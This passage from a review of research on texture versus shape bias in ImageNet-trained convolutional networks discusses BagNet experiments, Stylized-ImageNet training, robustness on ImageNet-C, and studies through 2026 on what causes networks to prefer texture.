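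A more direct test used texturised photographs, whose overall layout is scrambled. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the scrambled images, so it did not need the original layout for most of its correct answers. The method again favours VGG networks. Brendel and Bethge note that it does not work with ResNet or DenseNet designs, so they had no comparable figure for those networks.

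They then tested whether distant parts of an image affect the score independently. Let $\ell(x)$ be the score for a class, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change that masks one part of the image. For a BagNet, if the masked parts are farther apart than the width of a patch,

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

The left side is the drop in the score when all the parts are masked together, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each is masked alone. If masking a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 and masking the saddle lowers it by 1, masking both must lower it by 3. In a network that needed to find the wheel and saddle together, masking either one might remove most of the evidence, and masking both would then lower the score by less than the sum of the separate drops.

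Brendel and Bethge replaced evenly spaced squares, covering about a quarter of the image in total, with their average colour. They then measured the correlation between the drop in class score when all the squares were masked together and the sum of the drops when each was masked alone. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. The measure can miss interactions, since the correlation would be perfect even if the combined drop were always half the sum.

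In another test, they masked the 100 small squares that contributed most to a BagNet's answer, about an eighth of the image, and measured the probability an ordinary network still gave its original first choice. For comparison, they also masked squares chosen by four standard methods for finding the regions that matter to a network. Unlike the BagNet, these methods had access to the inner workings of the network under test. The table shows the results for BagNet-17 and DeepLIFT, the most effective of the four. A lower number means the masked squares mattered more.

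| Network tested | Squares chosen with BagNet-17 | Squares chosen with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |

Ordinary networks therefore also rely on the regions that a BagNet uses. But a network that recognised whole animals would also do worse if eyes and legs were removed from the image, so the test shows where the useful evidence is but not how a network combines it.

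Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part", and that VGG-16 comes closest to it. The qualification matters because their results show that deeper networks combine information across larger distances.

Later work also suggests that ResNet-50 makes some use of overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get about 1.2% of pairs right. BagNet-9 got 2.8%, BagNet-17 1.4%, BagNet-33 5.5% and ResNet-50 16.7%.

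Since the pieces are identical within a pair, ResNet-50 must have used something about how they fit together. Doshi and colleagues take the BagNets' failure as evidence that small details along the joins do not reveal the answer. The BagNets may instead have failed because the pictures imitate paintings, an unfamiliar style. That style could also have lowered ResNet-50's score, so 16.7% is a poor estimate of how much it uses arrangement in photographs.

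In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut each photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles. A ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, although the cuts also break up small contours.

### What the patches contain

To see what a BagNet had learned, Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. The flamingo patches showed beaks, and the groom patches showed where the suit meets the neck. The patches for the tench, a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. The network recognized book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confused them with websites and printed T-shirts.

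Geirhos and colleagues define a texture by its uniform statistics, which few of these patches have. Lines of text or rows of typewriter keys could qualify, but a beak or a single finger is better described as local shape. The maps of evidence for whole images also highlighted the contours of objects and the eyes and legs of animals. Texture contributed to some mistakes, as when a green blanket looked like guacamole.

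A patch's width does not determine whether it contains texture or shape. A patch 33 pixels wide may include a whole eye or wheel rim when the object is small in the photograph, but only fur when a cat fills the frame. A 9-pixel patch has much less room for recognisable parts, so BagNet-9's 70.0% top-5 accuracy is better evidence that very simple cues are powerful. Even so, a 9-pixel patch can contain a corner or a curved edge, and it also carries colour, which is neither shape nor texture. BagNets do much worse on Stylized-ImageNet, but repainting a photograph can distort its small contours as well as its texture.

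More recent studies explicitly distinguish texture from local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and treats distinctive structures that do not repeat as shape, however small. For example, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles but differ in local structure. By this definition, a BagNet that recognises a flamingo by its beak is using shape.

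Burgert and colleagues tested how much an ordinary network depends on texture by smoothing photographs with a filter that removes fine surface detail but largely preserves edges. Their ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on these images, which suggests that texture was not most of what it extracted from small patches.

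## 2018 to 2026: training networks to use shape, and the effect on robustness

If a network can classify most ImageNet photographs from small patches, training does little to make it learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation with Stylized-ImageNet, their repainted copy of ImageNet, in which small patches are less informative. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape-bias score of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. They also found that networks trained on a mixture of stylized and ordinary images classified damaged photographs more accurately, which they attributed to the use of shape. Later experiments confirmed that training on stylized images helps but cast doubt on whether the use of shape is the reason.

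### Building Stylized-ImageNet

The style transfer method used to make the cue-conflict images adjusts each image over many steps, which would have taken too long for more than a million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made the training images with adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a faster method that Huang and Belongie published in 2017. This also meant the training and test images were made with different techniques.

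AdaIN works on the feature maps of a trained network. Let $x$ be one feature map of the photograph and $s$ the corresponding map of the painting, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of a map over all its positions. The new map is

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(s)$$

Suppose a map of the photograph has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the new values are 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The feature is still strongest where it was strongest in the photograph, which preserves the layout, but its mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. A second network turns the altered maps back into an image.

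The paintings came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 works. Geirhos and colleagues stylized each photograph once, using a painting chosen at random. Each painting was therefore applied to roughly 16 training photographs, usually of unrelated classes. The same brushstrokes might appear on a lemur, a truck and a teapot, so they give no useful information about the label.

The procedure changes more than texture. A stylized photograph also takes on the painting's colours, so colour no longer predicts the label either.

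### What networks learned from the stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and the three BagNets on each dataset and tested them on both. The table shows top-5 accuracy for the combinations that involve stylized images.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylized | Trained and tested on stylized | Trained on stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
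| BagNet-33 | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy was more than 76 points lower on stylized versions. BagNet-9 fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on stylized images, even after training on them. Very small patches evidently contain much less useful information once a photograph has been stylized.

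BagNet-33 still reached 48.9%, even though it cannot use the arrangement of anything wider than 33 pixels. So a wider view helps more on Stylized-ImageNet than on ImageNet, but Stylized-ImageNet doesn't force a network to rely on global shape alone.

The contrast between 16.4% and 82.6% suggests that what a network learns from stylized images transfers well to photographs, but not the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues emphasised that they reached 82.6% without further training on ImageNet, but they report in the appendix that they started from networks already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be left over from that earlier training on the original photographs.

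The rise in the shape-bias score to 81% is harder to attribute to earlier training, which would have favoured texture. AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape after training on stylized images. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, object that the cue-conflict test is close to what these networks saw in training, since both sets of images come from style transfer. The two style-transfer techniques differ, but the objection still has some force. The filled silhouettes, which involve no style transfer, provide a partial check, and the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images classified them by shape more often than the ordinary one did.

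### Whether shape explains the gains

Geirhos and colleagues compared four ResNet-50 networks. The first was trained only on ImageNet, the second only on Stylized-ImageNet, and the third on both together. The fourth, which they called Shape-ResNet, was a copy of the third with further training on ImageNet alone.

The robustness test used ImageNet-C, a set of validation photographs with 15 kinds of simulated damage, including noise, blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression. The mean corruption error is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds, so lower is better. For object detection, the networks supplied the features for a system that draws a box around each object and names it. The score is the mean average precision over the object classes, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough.

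Geirhos and colleagues gave shape-bias scores for the first two networks but not for the two jointly trained ones.

| Training | Shape-bias score | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Mean corruption error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.18% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both together | not reported | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet | not reported | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

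The network trained only on stylized images (second row) relied strongly on shape, but it did not improve in average robustness or detection, and it lost almost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Only the two jointly trained networks showed gains. If a shape preference were enough to produce those gains, the network trained only on stylized images should show them too.

The corruption error understates what stylized training achieved. The network in the second row was much less accurate than the ordinary network on undamaged photographs, so a corruption error close to the ordinary network's means that damage reduced its accuracy less. It also did better than the ordinary network on almost all of a separate set of distortions, such as reduced contrast and added noise, and approached human accuracy on them without having trained on any.

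The network trained on stylised images had lower error than the ordinary network on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, including all three types of noise. For Gaussian noise, its error was 71.2, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary network. But it did worse on defocus blur (88.8 compared with 74.7) and zoom blur (90.9 compared with 79.9). Blur removes fine surface detail and leaves large outlines visible, so a network that recognised objects by their overall form should have handled it comparatively well. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings had added too much fine detail to the training images and that the network relied on sharp edges. Relying on sharp edges would be more consistent with using local shape than global shape.

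Joint training reduced the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, all except zoom blur and changes in brightness. This is the best evidence in the original study that stylized images improve robustness. Greater use of shape may have contributed, but the training images had also become far more varied, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

The gain in detection is similarly ambiguous. Geirhos and colleagues argued that detection should benefit from shape because bounding boxes follow an object's outline, but that would not explain why training on stylized images alone failed to help.

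Shape-ResNet had also received much more training than the ordinary network. It started from weights trained on ImageNet, then trained for 45 passes through the combined dataset, which is twice the size of ImageNet, and 60 more through ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues reported no results for a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs, so Shape-ResNet's advantage of 0.59 points in top-1 accuracy may be partly due to longer training.

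### Separating shape from stylization

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to teach networks shape without style transfer. They used edge maps, which show a photograph's contours as white lines on black or black lines on white, without colour or surface detail. If a preference for shape makes networks robust, training on edge maps should also improve robustness.

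Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the ordinary one was trained first on altered images and then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, which removes the large difference in starting accuracy that complicated the original comparison.

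The researchers also repainted edge maps in the styles of paintings and blended these stylized edge maps half and half with the original photographs. For the cue-conflict test, they used the 100 images whose shape and texture each belonged to one of the 20 classes. The scores in the table are calculated from their counts. The last column shows average accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, so higher is better.

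| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

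The network trained on edge maps classified images by shape four times as often as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on damaged photographs. The most robust network classified by shape in only 22 cases. All four networks trained on stylized images were more accurate on damaged photographs than the two trained without them.

Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It gave more shape answers, 46 against 34, but the stylized network has the higher shape-bias score because it almost never gave texture answers. A second test supports their description. They cut photographs into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts overall shape but keeps most surface detail. On photographs that all the networks had classified correctly when intact, the edge-map network's accuracy fell to 28.4%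 and the stylized network's to 35.6%.

The strength of the rebuttal depends on the measure used. Across the six networks, accuracy on damaged photographs has almost no correlation with shape answers, but a correlation of about 0.4 with the shape-bias score. Six networks are too few to establish a correlation of that size, but ignoring texture may still help somewhat, even if recognising more shapes does not.

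Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation, which means altering training images to make them more varied. In their view, a network becomes robust by training on images that vary widely but still resemble photographs, and its preference for shape is a by-product. Using styles from other ImageNet photographs helped nearly as much as using styles from paintings. The researchers reported similar findings with 200 classes and with larger networks, including ResNet-50.

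The experiment shows that teaching a network to classify by contours is not enough to make it robust. A supporter of the shape explanation could reply that edge maps teach the wrong kind of shape, since noise and blur easily disrupt their thin lines and a network that depends on those lines might therefore be fragile. Some other way of representing shape might still improve robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary network lacked the necessary features or merely gave them little weight. They froze all its filters and retrained only the normalisation-layer settings that scale and shift each feature map. Retraining on blurred images raised its accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining on stylized images raised the number of shape answers it gave on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130.

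Since the filters had not changed, the ordinary network must already have contained much of the shape information it needed. Baker and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2018 when they asked whether stronger cues might hide a network's shape information. The result also suggests an alternative to Stylized-ImageNet that needs less computation. Mummadi and colleagues applied the AdaIN formula inside the network during training, replacing the painting's mean and standard deviation with random numbers. This technique, which they call style randomisation, was enough on its own to raise the ordinary network's shape answers on the 400 images from 63 to 86.

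### Using both cues

If variety matters more than shape, suppressing texture may discard useful information. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) therefore describes a method for training networks to use both cues. The method adds cue-conflict images to the training set and labels each one with both its shape class and its texture class. A cat with elephant skin, for example, would be labeled both "cat" and "elephant". Stylized-ImageNet, by contrast, takes its styles from paintings, which belong to no ImageNet class, and uses only the original image's label.

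According to the same paper, networks biased towards either cue performed worse, while training on both labels improved accuracy and robustness. The method also rewards texture answers, so it is not designed to produce a high shape-bias score.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among 32 ResNet-50 networks that differed in how they were trained. They tested shape and texture with separate images and measured how highly each network ranked the right label. More accurate networks tended to do better with both cues. This is a correlation, and a network that is better at recognising objects in general should do better on both sets of images.

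Among the same networks, those with a stronger preference for texture on the usual cue-conflict images tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, which is the opposite of what the shape explanation predicts. But when Kim and colleagues compared different network designs trained in the same way, a stronger preference for shape went with higher accuracy. Because the link between the score and accuracy reverses depending on which networks are compared, it is a poor guide to training.

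Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny changes calculated to make it fail, can also raise the score, even though it isn't intended to teach shape. Kim and colleagues found that the 12 networks trained this way had a clearly stronger preference for shape than the ordinary ResNet-50, while three trained with methods designed to promote shape did not differ significantly from it. But when Kihara and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on sketches, where a preference for shape should help, it was 2.4 points less accurate than an ordinary one.

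Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, examined whether biases such as a preference for shape predict how well a network copes with new kinds of images. The study covered 48 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods. It considered shape bias, spectral biases (the use of coarse or fine image detail) and critical bands (the range of detail in which added noise most disrupts recognition). None of these was enough to predict performance across all the tests.

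Because the networks all share the same design, differences between them must come from training. Shape bias could still matter on particular tests, such as sketches, even if it fails as a general predictor. Gavrikov (2024) also warns against assuming that a preference for shape would help in medical tasks such as detecting melanoma.

Qiu (2024), in *Shape Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out of Distribution Robustness*, describes a consensus that shape-biased networks are more robust, but argues against treating this as a general rule.

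### New methods in 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to make networks use shape. Three methods from 2026 avoid stylized training images, and each changes a different part of the process.

Kihara and colleagues used data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. Such a camera responds mainly to edges as they move across its view. A network trained on event recordings of ImageNet photographs served as the teacher, and a ResNet-34 that saw the photographs themselves was the student. The student learned from the correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities for every class, a technique called distillation. Its training minimised

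$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first error measures how far the student's predictions are from the correct label, and the second measures how far they are from the teacher's predictions. The temperature $T$ spreads each network's probabilities more evenly over the classes, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher considers more likely. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, the weights on the two errors were 0.8 and 1.8.

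The student's shape-bias score was 37.5%, compared with 21.2% for an ordinary ResNet-34. The researchers also tested the networks on sketches and on photographs with rotated hues or very fine noise. To measure transfer, they froze each network and trained a new final layer for each of 19 other tasks. For comparison, they included a student whose teacher had learned from computer-drawn edge maps, a network trained on noisy photographs, and one trained jointly on ordinary and stylized photographs.

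| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Rotated hues | Sketches | Points lost to fine noise | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 23.7% | 29.6 | 73.5% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 28.1% | 12.2 | 75.1% |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 | 73.7% |
| Noisy photographs | 74.4% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 16.2 | 72.7% |
| Ordinary and stylized | 72.2% | 62.3% | 30.8% | 10.3 | 72.6% |

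Only the event-camera student improved on all four tests other than ImageNet, where it lost 4.2 points. But under heavy pixelation, which breaks up contours, it kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary network did. With a longer and more varied training recipe for both networks, its advantages in hue, sketches and transfer shrank to between 1.3 and 2.0 points, and its ImageNet deficit grew to 5.1 points.

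The edge-map student gives another reason to distrust the shape-bias score as a summary. It did about as well on sketches as the event-camera student, despite a shape-bias score of only 27.0%. It was also more vulnerable to fine noise than the ordinary network, which agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' finding that learning from edges does not by itself make a network robust. Joint training on stylized photographs again helped with sketches and noise, but it lowered accuracy on 12 of the 19 transfer tasks. This qualifies the gain in object detection that Geirhos and colleagues reported, though the transfer tasks involved classification.

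A different approach penalises a network for keeping information about texture. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, left each training image unchanged or altered it with blur, speckle noise or shifted colours. They attached a small side network to a ResNet-50 and trained it to tell which of the four versions it had received. The main network learned to make that task harder. If $\theta$ stands for its weights, $\eta$ for the size of each training step and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the side task changes the weights by

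$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{side}}}{\partial \theta}$$

Ordinary training would subtract the last term to reduce the side network's error. Adding it increases the error, which pushes the main network to discard information that reveals the alteration. The researchers combined this penalty with a final stage that compares parts of the image with five learned examples, or prototypes, for each class.

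The networks were trained on ten classes and tested on 450 cue-conflict images. Texture answers fell from 55.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 29.7%, and shape answers rose from 19.1% to 29.8%, which raised the shape-bias score from about 26% to 50%. Answers that matched neither cue replaced more than half of the lost texture answers. With the penalty but without the prototypes, shape answers did not rise, yet the score still rose from 26% to 28% because texture answers fell to 48.2%.

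Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, from 99.06%, though sorting photographs into ten broad classes is an easy test. The clearest benefit appeared when Anilkumar Girija and colleagues added heavy speckle noise to the cue-conflict images. The new network named the shape in 48.1% of cases, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary network. But speckle noise was also used in training, and the researchers did not test other kinds of damage. The side task also concerns artificial blur, noise and colour shifts, so a network could learn to ignore those without ignoring textures such as fur or elephant hide.

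In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) kept a trained network's filters fixed and increased the spacing between the positions that each max-pooling layer compares, so that each result drew on a wider area of the image. They trained only a new final layer for each task. The method needs very little computation because pooling has no weights to learn.

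The researchers tried this on six small datasets. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet with wider spacing in its convolutional filters.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Wider pooling | Wider filters, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
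| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Wider pooling helped on only two datasets and lowered the score on dog breeds by 12.8 points. Sawada and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards shape, but they did not run a cue-conflict test, and the loss on sketches is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Filters trained with one spacing may simply have worked less well with another. The network trained with wider filters from the start did better on sketches and silhouettes, but lost even more on dogs.

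They suggest using wider pooling when a dataset's images change little after fine detail is smoothed away, which they define as an average similarity to the originals above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Sketches, silhouettes, anime faces and traffic signs all pass that threshold, but wider pooling lowered accuracy on sketches and anime faces.

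## 2019 to 2026: where the preference for texture comes from

Methods that make networks use shape do not explain why ordinary training leads them to prefer texture. Researchers have considered five main causes. Convolutional networks build up their features from small patches, which may favour small details. The training objective may reward attention to surfaces, since telling 120 dog breeds apart requires looking at coats. Texture may predict the label better than shape does in the training photographs. Data augmentation may hide shape. Finally, simplicity bias may lead networks to use texture because it is the simpler cue, the idea behind Geirhos and colleagues' comparison with Occam's razor.

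Experiments suggest that the preference for texture comes mainly from the training images and how researchers prepare them, and less from the architecture and training objective. Networks show a simplicity bias in artificial tasks, but it is unclear whether texture is the simpler cue in photographs.

### Learning shape when shape is the label

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights on images with separate shape and texture labels. Some copies learned to classify the images by shape and others by texture. If convolution itself favours texture, the copies learning texture should need fewer images or fewer passes through them.

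The comparison used the 1,200 cue-conflict images from 2018 and damaged ImageNet photographs, where the type of damage, such as fog or motion blur, counted as the texture. Neither set allows a fair comparison, because nobody knows how well a perfect observer could do on each task. For example, style transfer might leave the texture clearer than the shape, which would make the texture easier for any learner.

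Navon figures avoid this problem. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s to study how people see wholes and details. Each is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Naming the shape and naming the texture involve the same 26 letters at different scales, and the best possible score is the same for both tasks. The researchers made 3,250 of these images, rotated by up to 45 degrees. They held out some letters in the role the network was not naming, so a network that named large letters was tested on ones built from unfamiliar small letters.

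Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and passes. BagNet-17, which sees only 17-pixel patches, learned the small letters better. This suggests the large letters require a wide view.

The result counts against Baker and colleagues' suspicion that convolutional networks would not learn global shape even from images chosen for that purpose. However, Navon figures look nothing like photographs, and only one of the two letters predicted the label in each task. The experiment therefore shows what the networks can learn, but not which cue they would rely on if both predicted the label.

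### Random crops

Standard ImageNet training rarely uses whole photographs. Each time an image comes up, the software cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of its area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. This makes the training data more varied and raises the network's accuracy. But a small crop from a photograph of an elephant may contain only part of its flank, and the label is still "elephant". Such a crop loses some or all of the animal's outline, but the texture of its hide remains as informative as before.

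Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained on random crops with networks trained on a fixed crop from the centre.

| Network | Shape-bias score, random crops | Shape-bias score, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
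| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

All four networks used shape more when trained on centre crops. Their lower accuracy probably does not explain the change, because the Inception-ResNet trained on centre crops gave more shape answers at every stage of training. Raising the minimum crop size in steps also raised ResNet-50's shape score while lowering its accuracy.

Cropping may also help explain why AlexNet's score varied so much between laboratories. Geirhos and colleagues later reported only 25.3% for a second implementation, which was trained with random crops. That implementation differed from their original in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

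Even when trained on centre crops, ResNet-50 classified images by texture more than twice as often as by shape. Random crops therefore strengthen the preference for texture but do not create it.

### Colour, blur and noise

Most photographs in large datasets show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects under widely varying conditions. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety encourages the use of texture. They altered a random half of the training images in various ways, without using style transfer. Used individually, Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect.

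The effects added up. Each row of the table keeps all the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
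| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Three-quarters of images altered | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network answered by shape more often than by texture, although it had never trained on a stylized image. Answers that matched neither cue stayed close to 40% throughout, so the rise in its score came from shape answers replacing texture answers.

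The loss in accuracy came mostly from the larger crops and the later changes. Colour distortion and blur together raised the score by 11 points with no loss on ImageNet. Most of the gain in accuracy on sketches also came early. Between the second row and the last, the score rose by more than 36 points, but accuracy on sketches rose by only 2.4.

These results show that changing the training images can reverse the preference while the architecture and labels stay the same. Blur and noise make fine texture both a less reliable guide to the label and harder to extract from the image, and the results do not show which effect causes the reversal.

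### The training objective

If the preference for texture comes from learning to distinguish similar labels, such as dog breeds, networks that learn without labels should show less of it. Hermann and colleagues tested several forms of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. One trained the network to tell whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Two others, Exemplar and SimCLR, trained the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. BigBiGAN jointly trained one network to generate images and another to encode them.

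Because these networks do not produce class labels, the researchers froze their convolutional filters and trained new final layers on ImageNet.

| Training objective | AlexNet score | ResNet-50 score | ResNet-50 top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 29.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Exemplar | 29.9% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
| BigBiGAN | not tested | 31.9% | 55.4% |
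| SimCLR | not tested | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Class labels, with SimCLR's image alterations | not tested | 40.4% | 76.3% |

Every network still favoured texture, so learning the filters without labels is not enough to remove the preference. Labels may still contribute, since the new final layers learned from them.

The rotation task had the clearest effect on both designs. Hermann and colleagues suggest that textures that look the same at any angle don't help a network detect rotation. But ResNet-50's shape answers were only slightly more frequent than those of the network trained on labels, at 14.2% compared with 13.5%. Its score rose because texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

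SimCLR had the highest shape-bias score of the self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, but its training also distorts colours and blurs images. A supervised network trained for as long with the same alterations scored even higher, so the alterations seem to matter more than the training objective. That network was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary supervised network, so a higher shape-bias score need not reduce accuracy.

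### Whether convolution is to blame

Hermann and colleagues also compared 16 accurate ImageNet networks trained with the same settings. The more accurate designs tended to have higher shape-bias scores, so architecture has some influence. But designs meant to resemble the primate visual system had no consistent advantage. Three such networks scored 14.9% (CORnet-Z), 20.3% (CORnet-S) and 36.7% (CORnet-R, which feeds a layer's output back into the same layer).

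Another test replaced every convolutional layer in ResNet-50 with local attention, which computes the weights for neighbouring positions from their content instead of using the same weights everywhere. This variant scored 20.2%, and a convolutional network trained the same way scored 23.2%. This is good evidence that convolution is not necessary for the preference for texture, although the attention, like convolution, covered only small neighbourhoods.

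Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that the preference comes from the architecture, because small receptive fields favour local detail and pooling discards the exact positions that define global shape. In this view, more data or augmentation may change a network's answers but not the underlying mechanism, and the preference returns when conditions change.

Kayyam supports the argument with a small experiment. Each 28-pixel-wide training image showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so shape and texture predicted the label equally well. On test images with the textures swapped, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified by texture. A convolutional network with sparser activity relied more on shape, which shows that design can affect the preference, but this advantage disappeared on textured digits and clothing.

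However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of convolution. Kayyam also tested a transformer and a plain network without convolutional layers, and all the designs did better on texture-only images than on shape-only images. The choice of cues may also have favoured texture, because stripes and dots differ all over the object, whereas a small square and a small circle differ mainly at the corners. Convolution could still make texture differences easier to use, but showing this would require shapes and textures of matched difficulty, as in the Navon figures.

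### Shape information that the classifier does not use

To measure how much shape information a network's layers contain, Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with centre crops. They trained one linear classifier to identify the shape of cue-conflict images from a given layer's activations, and another to identify the texture. Random guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25% accuracy.

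From the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. From ResNet-50's final feature maps, before averaging, they identified the shape in 66.2% of cases and the texture in 80.9%. Yet this ResNet-50's own classifications matched the shape in only 15.7% of cases.

Much of the shape information therefore survives the convolutional layers. It becomes harder to recover in AlexNet's final layers and after ResNet-50's averaging step, which suggests that the last stages discard some of it. Mummadi and colleagues later increased the number of answers based on shape without changing any filters, which fits this account. But a classifier trained to find shape may pick up information that the network never uses, and the experiment does not distinguish global shape from local shape.

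### Simplicity bias

The explanation based on simplicity needs a way to measure how simple a cue is that doesn't depend on which cues networks prefer. Calling texture simple because networks prefer it would be circular.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue as simpler if the boundary that uses it to separate the classes needs fewer straight pieces. For example, if one input is positive for every example of class A and negative for every example of class B, a single cut at zero separates them. If the classes instead alternate along that input in five bands, the boundary needs four cuts.

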